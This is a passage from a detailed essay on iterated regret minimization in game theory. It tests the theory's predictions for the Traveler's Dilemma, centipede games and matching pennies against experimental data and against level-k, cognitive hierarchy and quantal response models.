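### The opposite ordering for weak dominance

Halpern and Pass arrived at this ordering by reversing an earlier solution to a similar conflict in iterated weak dominance, where players first allow for every strategy and then disregard the deleted ones. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler resolved that conflict by having players give deleted strategies an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that no strategy is ever entirely ruled out.

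For example, a claim of 99 does better than 98 only if the other traveler claims 100, and does worse if the other claims 98 or 99. A traveler who considers 100 possible, but infinitely less likely than 99, will therefore prefer 98. Repeating this reasoning lowers the claim to 2. A traveler who reasons this way mainly believes that the other is rational and treats irrational play as a remote possibility, whereas under iterated regret minimization the remote possibility is rational play.

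Infinitesimal probabilities would not justify a claim of 97, because a traveler who is almost certain that the other will claim 97 still does best by claiming 96. Brandenburger and his colleagues showed that the beliefs needed to justify weak dominance cannot hold in one broad class of models, but *Common assumption of rationality* later proved that suitable models exist outside that class.

### Attempts to restore common knowledge

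Cui, Luo and Sim (2013), in *A New Epistemic Logic Model of Regret Games*, objected to giving rationality such a low priority, since they regard common knowledge of rationality as an essential premise of game theory. Their model starts with every possible pair of claims. Someone then announces publicly that both travelers are rational, meaning that neither makes a claim with more regret than necessary. Each such announcement eliminates the pairs for which it is false. They reported that two announcements leave only (97, 97).

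Bobbio found that Cui, Luo and Sim's definitions give the claims from 96 to 100, not just 97. They had reached 97 by recalculating regrets in the smaller game, but their model calculates regrets only once, from the full game. A claim of 95 therefore still counts as an alternative, so the claims from 96 to 100 remain tied and further announcements change nothing. Bobbio still considered this range a good solution, and certainly better than (2, 2).

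He proposed a model that keeps every pair of claims and ranks them by plausibility. Evidence that the players are rational moves some pairs to the top without eliminating the rest, so a player can later change his mind. Bobbio and Cui (2018) developed this approach in *A Plausibility Model for Regret Games*. They acknowledged that the 2013 definition did not recalculate regrets, corrected it, and obtained common belief in rationality at the end of the process.

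However, "rational" has a narrow meaning in this result. A traveler who believes the other will claim 97 can still gain a dollar by claiming 96. Claiming 97 counts as rational only if the traveler compares it with claims that remain plausible and ignores others that the airline would accept. Halpern and Pass's version seems more convincing as an account of someone's reasons, because their traveler claims 97 without expecting the other to do so.

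### Doubt without iteration

Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, avoid the puzzle by not iterating. In their main version of minimax regret equilibrium, each player assigns probability 1 − *ε* to the others playing their equilibrium strategies and is completely uncertain about what they will play with the remaining probability *ε*. The player picks the strategy, possibly a randomized one, that minimizes the largest expected regret. This gives a Nash equilibrium when *ε* is 0 and a single round of minimax regret when *ε* is 1. Players don't need to know that the others are rational. In support, Renou and Schlag cite a wide range of experiments in which most participants seemed unsure whether others would avoid strictly dominated strategies.

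In one of their examples, Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 has a strictly dominant action, b.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 2 | 4, 5 |
| b | 2, 0 | 5, 1 |

If Player 1 trusts Player 2 to choose b, he will also choose b and get 5. In Renou and Schlag's model, he chooses b as long as *ε* is below one third. Above that, he chooses a with probability 2/3, which protects him against getting only 2. Iterated regret minimization with pure strategies selects a for Player 1 however small the doubt, because the largest regret is 1 for a and 2 for b.

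In their pricing model with two firms and no production costs, an *ε* of 0.1 raises the average price from zero to about 26% of the monopoly price. So a little doubt can have a large effect without any iteration. But somebody has to choose *ε*, and the players' expectations have to be mostly correct. Halpern and Pass wanted to avoid relying on mostly correct expectations, because strangers who play a game once have no obvious way to form them.

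### When the primary belief is too cautious

Halpern and Pass give a game in which their procedure keeps a strategy that iterated strict dominance removes.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets 1 from b and 0 from a, whatever Player 2 does. Iterated strict dominance therefore deletes a, after which Player 2 chooses y and both players get 1. Under minimax regret, Player 2's maximum regret is 1 for x and 100 for y, so the first round deletes y. Only x is left by the time Player 2 considers that Player 1 is rational, so Player 2 gets 0.

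Choosing x is defensible with these payoffs, since it has the higher expected payoff if there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that Player 1 chooses a. But the procedure would still select x if the 100 were a 2. To justify x then, Player 2 would need to think there was more than a 1 in 3 chance that Player 1 would choose a, which is always worse for Player 1. Minimax regret does not take into account how likely a mistake is, and the priority ordering prevents later beliefs from correcting this.

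A more serious failure occurs in a coordination game where two players each choose a number from 1 to *n*. If both choose *k*, each gets *k*. A player who chooses one more than the other loses 2, and a player gets 0 in every other case. The table gives one player's payoffs for *n* = 3.

| Own choice | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
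| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

The first round deletes 3. In the smaller game, choosing 1 has a maximum regret of 2 and choosing 2 has a maximum regret of 3, so the second round deletes 2 and both players choose 1. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, and the procedure selects the one that is worst for both players. With more numbers, it deletes the highest remaining number in each round until only 1 is left.

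Halpern and Pass also consider a version with 20 numbers, in which matching on *k* pays 2^*k* and choosing *k* when the other player chooses one less costs 2 + 2^(*k* − 1). The procedure again selects 1, which pays 2, although matching on 20 would pay more than a million. They suggest that players might avoid 20 for fear of losing more than half a million. But the largest regret of choosing 20 is 1,048,578, and for every other number it is 1,048,576. The procedure deletes 20 because of this difference of 2, then deletes every other number except 1 because of similar differences of 2. It's hard to believe that anyone would give up the larger prizes over such a small difference, let alone repeat the reasoning for 19 rounds.

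Caution is easier to defend when there are only two options. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose a and 10 if both choose b. If only one chooses b, that player loses 10 and the other gets nothing. Minimax regret selects a because its largest regret is 10, while b's is 11. Action a also has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin. Game theorists call the equilibrium (a, a) risk dominant, and Halpern and Pass show that minimax regret always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric coordination games with two actions.

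### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and prior beliefs

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant, and every theory discussed so far predicts it. Halpern and Pass show that iterated regret minimization also predicts defection in every round of a repeated game, even one that continues forever. Nash equilibrium allows cooperation in the infinite game if the players care enough about the future.

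Suppose the game has ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that your opponent defects in round 1, then cooperates for the rest of the game if you defected in round 1 and defects for the rest if you cooperated. Cooperating in round 1 would leave you with at most 9 points, while constant defection would have earned 46, so the regret is at least 37. The largest possible regret from constant defection is 35, against an opponent who defects in round 1 and would then have rewarded cooperation. The first round of deletion therefore removes every strategy that begins by cooperating.

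The opponent responsible for this result rewards defection and punishes cooperation, which Halpern and Pass call extremely unreasonable. They also doubt that people could consider every strategy, since a player in the ten-round game has 2^1023 of them. They therefore start with a smaller set, which can represent either a player's prior beliefs or the strategies simple enough to think about. In their example, each player expects the other to play tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move) for some number of rounds and defect from then on.

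This reverses the prediction. In the ten-round game, constant defection now has a largest regret of 18, because an opponent who played tit for tat throughout would have cooperated for nine rounds. A player who cooperates with a cooperative opponent until the last round or two has a largest regret of 3. Halpern and Pass say that in a long game the only strategy that minimizes regret is to defect in the last round alone. With the payoffs used here, switching to defection one round earlier or never switching gives the same largest regret, but all three strategies involve cooperating for most of the game.

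The result looks much more like human behavior, but it depends on the starting set. The same rule predicts constant defection with one set and almost constant cooperation with another. Halpern and Pass also let players start with different sets. If each player considers only the strategies that the others use in some Nash equilibrium, minimizing regret is the same as choosing a best response, and that equilibrium becomes a possible prediction. In the Traveler's Dilemma, if both travelers consider only claims up to 50, the procedure gives 47 instead of 97. Anyone who chooses the starting set after seeing the data can therefore fit very different behavior. Halpern and Pass concede that the choice of set needs "better motivation". Until someone provides it, the fairest tests of the model start with every strategy or fix a smaller set in advance.

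### Irrelevant alternatives

Decision theorists object more generally that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether you prefer A to B should not depend on whether C is also available. Suppose a street vendor can stock one of three products, and profits depend on the weather.

| Product | Profit in sun | Profit in rain | Largest regret with only A and B | Largest regret with all three |
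|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | −5 | 8 | | 11 |

When only A and B are available, the vendor stocks A. When C is also available, the vendor stocks B, even though C is the worst of the three by the same rule. C raises the best possible profit in rain from 3 to 8, so the regret from stocking A, which earns 0 in rain, also rises from 3 to 8.

Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Renou and Schlag accept this and do not find it disturbing, because experiments suggest that people do choose this way. The rule also obeys a weaker principle, by which adding an option that isn't best in any state of the world doesn't change how the existing options compare.

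That is a reasonable defense of minimax regret as a description of behavior. It is less helpful for the iterated version, which drops a claim of 95 from the calculation even though the player can still make it. Experiments that change the available options do not show that people ignore an available option once they have decided against it.

### An evolutionary argument

A rule can also be worth following because it yields high payoffs across many games, whatever its users believe in any one game. Franke and Galeazzi tested this in *On the Evolution of Choice Principles* with 10,000 randomly generated two-player games. Each player had between 2 and 10 actions, and every payoff was a random whole number from 0 to 10. Regret minimizers who applied different numbers of rounds of minimization played against each other and against expected utility maximizers. The simplest utility maximizers chose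 a best reply to an arbitrary belief about the opponent, and those at each higher level chose a best reply to an opponent one level below.

Utility maximizers did well when they reasoned exactly one step further than their opponents, but they could do worse by reasoning further than that. For example, the simplest ones earned an average of 6.74 against each other. Players one level higher earned 7.13 against them, but players two levels higher earned only 6.64. Regret minimizers had less need to guess how deeply an opponent reasoned. Those who used two rounds, as the Traveler's Dilemma requires, earned 7.05 against each other. Using more than three rounds made no difference in any of the games.

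When reasoning didn't reduce payoffs, though, utility maximizers at the highest level tested earned 7.39 against each other, and no small group of rivals did well enough against them to spread. Franke and Galeazzi attribute this to the limit on the levels they tested, since players who reasoned one step further could generally invade. The case for regret minimization is stronger when reasoning lowers payoffs. If each extra step deducts between about 0.01 and 0.31 points, a population that uses two rounds of regret minimization can resist small groups of invaders, although mixtures of simple utility maximizers can also be stable. If the deduction is larger and rises at least in proportion to the number of steps, simple utility maximizers take over.

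Franke and Galeazzi also note that their utility maximizers might have earned more with better beliefs, for instance by treating all of an opponent's possible actions as equally likely. This weakens the comparison considerably, because utility maximizers with arbitrary beliefs are easier to outperform. Franke and Galeazzi used random games because they did not know which kinds of games were common while human reasoning was evolving, and a rule's success could depend heavily on which kinds were common.

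## How close do its predictions come to what people do?

In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the game once, with claims from 2 to 100 and a reward of 2. Each entrant submitted a strategy, which could be a random mixture of claims, and a belief about the average strategy of the others. Of the 51 entrants, 45 chose a single claim. Halpern and Pass report that 38 of those claims were 90 or higher, including 33 that were 95 or higher, and only 3 were the equilibrium claim of 2. Most of these people must have known the equilibrium argument, so ignorance of it can hardly explain their choices.

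A claim of 97 earned the most against all the submitted strategies, an average of $85.09, and a claim of 2 earned the least, $3.92. Halpern and Pass point out that their procedure also selects 97.

But this doesn't show that anyone chose by minimizing regret. A claim does well when it is just below many of the others, and most claims were near the top of the range. An entrant could have reached 97 by expecting a claim of 98, by guessing, or by minimizing regret. And 97 could do best only because the entrants did not all follow the procedure. If everyone else had claimed 97, a claim of 96 would have earned more.

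About a fifth of the entrants chose the cooperative claim of 100. One round of minimax regret keeps 100, tied with the claims from 96 to 99, but iterated regret minimization deletes it in the second round. Even though no belief about the other traveler makes 100 a best response, someone who minimized regret only once could claim it without being generous or making a mistake. The high claims as a group fit one round better than two, although a traveler who hoped for cooperation would also claim 100.

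Halpern and Pass suggest another reading, in which everyone uses a mixed strategy that comes close to minimizing regret. This would produce a spread of claims similar to the one Becker and his colleagues observed. But the entrants could submit mixed strategies, and 45 of the 51 did not. A few may have randomized privately before choosing a number, but it seems more likely that different people chose different claims for different reasons.

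### How claims respond to the penalty

Varying the size of the reward and penalty is a better test, because it has no effect on the equilibrium but a large effect on the regret prediction. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt did this in an experiment published in 1999. According to Holt's *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (2005), each session had about 10 to 12 participants, who made claims from 80 to 200 cents and met a new, randomly chosen partner in each of 10 rounds. The penalty was 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 80 cents, depending on the session. Halpern and Pass describe the lowest allowed claim as equal to the penalty, but Holt puts it at 80 cents throughout.

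With these limits, the first round of deletion keeps every claim from 200 − 2*p* upward, and the second leaves only 201 − 2*p*. A penalty of 80 needs a separate calculation, because the formula would give a claim below the minimum. At that penalty, the largest regret is 119 for a claim of 80, 118 for a claim of 81 and 159 for anything higher, so 81 survives because its largest regret is the smallest. The table compares the predictions with the average claims, all in cents. The figures for the first round are approximate.

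| Penalty | Nash equilibrium | Regret prediction | Average in first round | Average in last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 191 | about 180 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 181 | about 180 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 161 | between 100 and 150 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 151 | between 100 and 150 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 101 | somewhat above 120 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | about 120 | 81 |

The first-round averages matter most for a theory about inexperienced players. They fall as the penalty rises, as the theory predicts, but less steeply. Between the smallest and largest penalties, the average drops from about 180 to about 120, while the prediction drops from 191 to 81. Ordinary mistakes could explain some of this difference. Players can only claim between 80 and 200, so careless choices tend to pull averages near either limit toward the middle.

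The averages for the last three rounds, from Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, look more favorable to the theory. They differ from the regret predictions by 13 cents on average, and from the equilibrium by 54 cents. By then, however, the participants had played at least seven partners and had some idea of what people claim, so they no longer fit the theory's assumption that the other player might do anything. Also, with penalties of 20 and 50, the final averages are closer to the equilibrium than to the regret prediction.

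Iterated regret minimization also cannot explain how claims changed over the rounds, because it predicts a single claim for each penalty, regardless of players' experience. With a penalty of 50, claims began above the predicted 101 and ended below it, close to the equilibrium. With a penalty of 5, they moved away from the equilibrium, rising from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth.

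Groups can also differ widely under the same rules. Holt ran the game with a penalty of 10 in a class at the University of Virginia, with ten teams of two. The average claim was 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, both far below the regret prediction of 181, and claims in the tenth round ranged from 110 to 200. Law students in a behavioral game theory class, with the same penalty and limits, averaged about 180. Under the theory, lowering claims by that much would require raising the penalty from 10 to about 30. These were teaching exercises, so they deserve less weight than the main experiment, but they show that how well the predictions fit can depend heavily on who is playing.

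### Games played only once

Goeree and Holt avoided the problem of learning by having 50 students play each version of the Traveler's Dilemma only once. Students could claim from 180 to 300 cents, and the penalty was 5 cents in one version and 180 cents in the other. They played other games in between, and the order of the two versions varied between sessions.

The average claim was 280 with the small penalty and 201 with the large one. Iterated regret minimization predicts 291 and 180, while the equilibrium is 180 in both cases. The results with the large penalty do not distinguish the two theories, because both predict 180, which nearly 80% of the students claimed. With the small penalty, the regret prediction is much closer to the average claim.

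Most students claimed more than the average of 280. Goeree and Holt report that roughly 80% of them chose the highest possible claim, 300. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* describes the same data more loosely, putting about 80% of claims between 290 and 300. On either account, the remaining fifth must have averaged about 200 to 220, well below any claim that regret minimization allows. The claims from 290 to 300 are exactly the ones that survive the first round of deletion. The second round leaves only 291, so if most students chose 300, one round again describes them better than two.

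Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, test the second round more sharply. They gave each player a separate reward and penalty, so they could change one player's without changing the other's. Raising one player's penalty lowered that player's claim by as much as raising both players' penalties did.

The second round of regret minimization predicts that your claim will barely fall when only your own penalty rises. Take the version with claims from 2 to 100. If both penalties are 2, each traveler claims 97, and if both are 20, each claims 61. Now suppose that your penalty is 20 and the other traveler's is 2. After the first round, you might still claim anything from 60 to 100, and the other traveler anything from 96 to 100. In the second round, you claim 95, because it is lower than anything the other traveler might still claim and its largest regret is only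 4. Your claim therefore falls only from 97 to 95, whereas the experiment suggests that it should fall about as far as it does when both penalties rise.

A single round of minimax regret does better here, since it uses only your own payoffs. Raising your penalty from 2 to 20 lowers the bottom of your range from 96 to 60, whatever the other traveler's penalty is. However, Becchetti and colleagues found that players with a low penalty also claimed less when the other player's penalty rose. Neither version of the theory predicts this, because in both the low-penalty player's answer stays the same. The finding makes sense if people expect a traveler with a large penalty to be more careful, and lower their own claims in response.

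A later experiment, in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), studied the beliefs from which people start reasoning in the Traveler's Dilemma, which concern what a player who did not think strategically would claim. If those beliefs differ from person to person, a theory that predicts the same claim for everyone can at best describe the average player. Another experiment in the same work tested how well people understand the task they are given. Compared with plain, fairly standard instructions, some combinations of reinforcement methods eliminated half of the choices that failed to maximize earnings, and better instructions achieved a similar reduction. Some of the disagreement between any theory and the laboratory data may therefore come from participants' confusion.

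### Matching pennies

The strongest evidence for the second round comes from a different game, asymmetric matching pennies. Goeree and Holt ran two one-shot versions, in which Player 1's payoff when both players choose a was either 320 or 44. In the 44 version, Player 1's largest regret is 40 for a and 4 for b, so the first round leaves only b for Player 1, and Player 2 then chooses a.

| Choice | Observed | Equilibrium | Regret, pure strategies | Regret, mixed strategies |
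|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a when matching on a pays 320 | 96% | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Player 2 chooses b in that game | 84% | 87.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Player 1 chooses b when matching on a pays 44 | 92% | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| Player 2 chooses a in that game | 80% | 91% | 100% | 50% |

The pure version of iterated regret minimization identifies the more common choice in all four cases. The equilibrium is accurate for Player 2 but badly wrong about Player 1, who reacts strongly to a change in his own payoff that, in equilibrium, would not affect his behavior. The mixed version of regret minimization predicts Player 1's choices well but wrongly predicts that Player 2 will choose each option half the time.

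One round of pure minimax regret isn't enough to explain Player 2's behavior, because a and b have the same largest regret for him. He has a reason to prefer one only when he considers what Player 1 is likely to do, which the second round adds. But he could also choose b without thinking about regret, by seeing that a payoff of 320 will tempt Player 1 to choose a and that b is the better reply.

### Centipede games

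Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiments in 1992, using games of four and six moves. The players start with two piles of money, one of 40 cents and one of 10. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pile and leaves the other player the smaller one, or passes, which doubles both piles. If nobody takes the larger pile, Player 1 receives it at the end.

In the six-move game, Player 1's largest regret from always passing is $3.20, which occurs if Player 2 takes at the sixth move. Player 1 then gets $3.20, when taking at the fifth would have paid $6.40. Taking at the fifth move has a largest regret of $19.20, because Player 1 could have had $25.60 by passing if Player 2 never took. Taking earlier has an even larger regret. Player 2's largest regret is $1.60 for waiting until the sixth move to take and $9.60 for taking at the fourth. The first round of deletion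 therefore leaves each player with one plan, and play continues until the last move, when Player 2 takes. The same is true of the four-move game.

Participants usually stopped much later than the equilibrium predicts and much earlier than iterated regret minimization predicts. Iriberri and colleagues report that only 37 of the 662 games ended at the first move, as the equilibrium predicts, and only 23 lasted to the end. Most ended in the middle or later moves, and the results changed little as people played more games.

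Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. If players minimize regret with a mixed strategy, each has a 1/7 chance of stopping one turn earlier than in the pure version. Nearly three quarters of the games would still reach the last move, far more than actually did. If Player 1 assumes from the start that Player 2 will never pass at the last move, Player 1's best plan is to stop one move before the end, which is still later than most people stopped.

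This failure is more serious than Halpern and Pass's discussion suggests. They cite McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment as evidence that people cooperate for some time but rarely throughout, and they say the centipede experiments used linear payoffs. Their theory does predict stopping partway through when payoffs are linear and the penalty is suitable. But McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs grew exponentially, so the experiment counts against the theory. Whether the penalty changes behavior in the linear game as predicted is a separate question, and Halpern and Pass called for more experiments on how sensitive play is to the payoffs.

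Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey later studied a centipede game in which the total money stays the same and passing changes only how the players divide it. Fewer than half of the pairs played the equilibrium at first, but that was a much larger share than in the growing game, and people moved closer to the equilibrium with experience. The two games differ in the direction regret minimization would suggest, because a player who stops early can miss only a limited gain when the total is fixed, whereas in the growing game the missed gain can be many times what the player received.

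However, Fey and his colleagues changed the incentives to pass as well as the total. Wang's *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (2015) separated these changes in an experiment with 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh. It used two three-move versions of the game, one in which the total grew and one in which it stayed fixed. Wang chose the payoffs so that, in both versions, Player 1 should pass if they believe the chance that Player 2 will also pass is above one third, and Player 2 should pass if they believe the chance that Player 1 will pass again is above two thirds.

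These thresholds also determine the regret predictions. Player 1's threshold is one third, which means that stopping can cause him twice as much regret as passing, so he passes. Player 2 stops because his threshold is two thirds, and passing can therefore cause him twice as much regret as stopping. A player who cares only about regret over his own money should behave the same way in both versions.

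Wang also asked the players what they expected their opponents to do. In both versions, the share of players whose choices maximized their earnings given their stated beliefs was not significantly below 80%, but it was higher when the total was fixed. Wang explains the difference by supposing that some players value a larger total for both people. Minimax regret over a player's own earnings does not explain it. The high overall share also raises doubt about Halpern and Pass's starting point, because it suggests that most people form expectations about their opponents and act on them.

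On the other hand, Wang's players did not have the confidence in each other's rationality that the usual defense of equilibrium requires. Second movers who saw the first mover pass found it especially hard to keep believing that he was rational and that he expected them to be rational too. Halpern and Pass are right that common knowledge of rationality is a poor assumption for these games, even if people who lack it do not guard equally against every possible move.

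Chess players have plenty of practice at reasoning backward, but two studies of how they play the centipede game reached conflicting results. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that chess players stopped at the first move far more often than participants in earlier experiments had. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players rarely stopped there, and that people who used backward induction successfully in other games did not necessarily use it in this one. They suggested that their players might have seen the centipede game as a game of cooperation.

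Both studies assumed that chess players have common knowledge of one another's rationality. Wang objects that an experimenter can't verify this, and that what matters is what each player believes about the other. Two groups of equally skilled players could behave very differently if one expected opponents to stop and the other expected them to pass. Iterated regret minimization can't explain such a difference when it starts from the full set of strategies, because it makes the same prediction whether the opponent is a chess master or a beginner.

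## Do other non-equilibrium models explain the same choices better?

The travelers that Halpern and Pass describe form no expectation about each other, but most of the players in Wang's experiment formed one and acted on it. The main rival theories assume that players have such expectations. In the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, people respond sensibly to an oversimplified view of how others think. In quantal response equilibrium, people's expectations about others are correct, but everyone makes mistakes in choosing.

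### Level-k reasoning

The level-k model starts with an imaginary level-0 player who follows a simple rule, usually choosing every strategy with equal probability. Each higher level best-responds to the level below.

```
level 0:  plays each of the n available strategies with probability 1/n
level k:  plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff
          against a level k-1 opponent
```

Much of the early evidence came from guessing contests. In an experiment Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, groups of 15 to 18 people each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won a prize. If the fraction is below 1, everyone picks 0 in equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, point out that nobody did so at first. Guesses bunched around 50 times the fraction, 50 times its square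 and 50 times its cube, which are the guesses of players at levels 1, 2 and 3. For a fraction of two thirds, these are about 33, 22 and 15.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, a level-1 traveler thinks the other is equally likely to make any of the 99 claims from 2 to 100. Suppose he considers raising his own claim from *s* to *s* + 1. He gains a dollar against each of the 99 − *s* claims above *s* + 1. He loses *p* if the other claims *s*, because he no longer matches that claim, and *p* − 1 if the other claims *s* + 1, because he no longer undercuts it. The average change in his payoff is therefore

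```
[(99 - s) - (2p - 1)] / 99
```

This is positive when *s* is below 100 − 2*p*, zero when *s* equals 100 − 2*p*, and negative above that. A level-1 traveler is therefore indifferent between 100 − 2*p* and 101 − 2*p*, and prefers both to every other claim. With a reward of 2, he claims 96 or 97.

Iterated regret minimization also selects 97. The two numbers in the formula, 99 − *s* and 2*p* − 1, are the largest regrets from claiming too little and from claiming too much. Both theories select the claim that balances these numbers, so they give nearly the same answer for every reward up to 49. For rewards from 50 to 96, a level-1 traveler claims 2 and a regret minimizer claims 3.

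The laboratory versions of the game don't separate the theories either. When claims ran from 80 to 200 cents, a level-1 player, who averages over everything the other traveler might do, would have claimed 190 or 191 with a penalty of 5, and 100 or 101 with a penalty of 50. The regret predictions were 191 and 101. So even if claims track the penalty closely, they support the level-1 explanation as much as the regret explanation.

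Higher levels add little in this game. A level-2 traveler undercuts level 1 and claims 95 or 96, and each further level lowers the claim by about another dollar, so reaching the equilibrium would take more than 90 levels.

The experiment by Becchetti and colleagues, which gave the two travelers different penalties, is more useful. A level-1 player looks only at his own penalty, which would explain why raising both penalties lowered a player's claim no more than raising his own did. Level 1 can't explain why players with a low penalty also responded to the other player's penalty, but level 2 can. If your penalty is 2 and the other traveler's is 20, a level-1 opponent claims 60 or 61, so at level 2 you claim just below that. A population with both levels would change its claims in the observed direction in both cases, and neither version of regret minimization would. The fit isn't exact, because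 level-2 players would respond much less to a rise in their own penalty alone.

### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-2 player makes the implausible assumption that everyone else is at level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead allows for opponents at every level below his own. Players' levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean *τ*.

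```
share of people at level k:            f(k) = e^(-τ) τ^k / k!
share of level h, as level k sees it:  f(h) / [f(0) + ... + f(k-1)],  for h < k
```

If the average level is 1.5, for example, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3, and the rest higher. A level-2 player thinks that 40% of others choose at random and 60% are at level 1.

In the Traveler's Dilemma with a reward of 2, suppose level-1 players claim 97. Level-2 players then claim 96. Level-3 players also claim 96, because they expect to meet more people at 97 than at 96, and undercutting the larger group pays better. Players at level 4 and above claim 95. The model therefore predicts that over three quarters of people claim between 95 and 97, and that the rest are spread evenly over the whole range.

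That roughly matches the game theorists' claims, except that about a fifth of them claimed exactly 100, while the model predicts that almost nobody does. A modeler could get closer by assuming that level-0 players always claim 100, which would put level 1 at 99 and level 2 at 98. But a modeler who picks the level-0 rule after seeing the claims can fit many different patterns, just as Halpern and Pass could by picking the starting set of strategies.

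### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, in 1995. A player chooses every strategy with some probability, and strategies with higher expected payoffs get higher probabilities. In the usual logit version,

```
P(j) = exp[λ π(j)] / (sum of exp[λ π(l)] over all strategies l)
```

where *π*(*j*) is the expected payoff of strategy *j* against opponents who also choose in this way. Everyone's probabilities have to satisfy the formula at once, which is why it counts as an equilibrium. The parameter *λ* measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows without limit their behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium.

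In the Traveler's Dilemma, raising a claim from *s* to *s* + 1 changes the expected payoff by

```
Pr(other claims more than s+1) - (p-1) Pr(other claims s+1) - p Pr(other claims s)
```

The penalty therefore affects behavior directly. When *λ* is close to 0, the other traveler's claims are almost uniform, so the most likely claim is 96 or 97, as in level 1. When *λ* is 0.1, a claim is about 37% as likely as one that earns 10 dollars more, and an approximate solution puts the median claim near 87 for a reward of 2 and near 50 for a reward of 20. QRE also predicts a spread of claims rather than a single number such as 97. It doesn't predict a spike at 100, because it makes 100 about as likely as the claims just below it.

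Asymmetric matching pennies separates QRE from level-k more clearly. The table compares Goeree and Holt's results with the predictions of a QRE with *λ* = 0.05 and of the first two levels in the level-k model.

| Choice | Observed | QRE | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a when matching on a pays 320 | 96% | 82% | a | a |
| Player 2 chooses b in that game | 84% | 78% | indifferent | b |
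| Player 1 chooses b when matching on a pays 44 | 92% | 64% | b | b |
| Player 2 chooses a in that game | 80% | 64% | indifferent | a |

QRE predicts all four directions correctly, including Player 1's response to his own payoff, which Nash equilibrium misses. But it understates how strongly people responded. No value of *λ* takes Player 1 much above 85% in the first game or two thirds in the second. Levels 1 and 2 also predict the directions correctly, and as in iterated regret minimization, the second step breaks Player 2's tie. Player 2's behavior, which seemed to be the best evidence for a second round of regret minimization, is therefore equally good evidence for level 2.

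### Separating regret from level 1

In games with two players and two actions each, a single round of minimax regret and level 1 always predict the same choice, as long as players use pure strategies. If action *a* earns *x* more than *b* against one of the opponent's actions and *y* less against the other, the largest regret is *y* for *a* and *x* for *b*, so minimax regret selects *a* when *x* is greater than *y*. A level-1 player assumes the opponent chooses each action with equal probability, which makes *a* worth (*x* − *y*)/2 more on average, so the player selects *a* under the same condition.

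In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity* (Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel, 2026), each participant played 78 two-by-two games without feedback, covering every way of giving each player the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Participants took both roles in asymmetric games, so each made 144 choices. A version of level-k that breaks ties in favor of the less variable payoff matched the overall pattern best, and most individuals' choices were consistent with it. But in these games, a level-1 player and a regret minimizer make the same choice unless there is a tie.

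In one of the ties, a coordination game that Camilo Moore and colleagues call g70, both players get 4 if they both choose A. Each action has the same average payoff and the same largest regret, so minimax regret does not break the tie. Their level-k rule selects B for both players because its payoffs vary less, but 52% of choices in each role were A.

With three or more possible choices for the opponent, the theories can disagree.

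| | Other chooses x | Other chooses y | Other chooses z | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| b | 13 | 13 | 5 | 10.33 | 5 |

A level-1 player chooses b because it does better on average, but a regret minimizer chooses a because b could leave him with a regret of 5. He ignores the fact that b is better against two of the three columns.

*Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?* (García-Pola, 2020) compares minimax regret with level-k reasoning in an experiment. The two predict the same behavior in a surprisingly large number of the games that experimenters had already tested. García-Pola identified conditions under which this happens and used them to design games that separate minimax regret from level 1. Nobody in his experiment systematically minimized regret, and neither did anybody in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's earlier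 data, which he reanalyzed. In UNSW Business School's *Do leaders make strategic decisions to minimise regret?*, he suggested that previous research might have mistakenly attributed people's choices to the anticipation of regret.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games show how the separation can work. Two players each guess a number, and each earns more the closer their guess is to a target times the other's guess. Each player has a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5, a lower limit of 100 or 300, and an upper limit of 500 or 900. Suppose for simplicity that each unit of distance reduces earnings by the same amount. If your target is 0.7, your limits are 100 and 900, and the other player guesses between 300 and 500, your ideal guess lies between 210 and 350. Level 1 and minimax regret both predict that you will guess the midpoint, 280.

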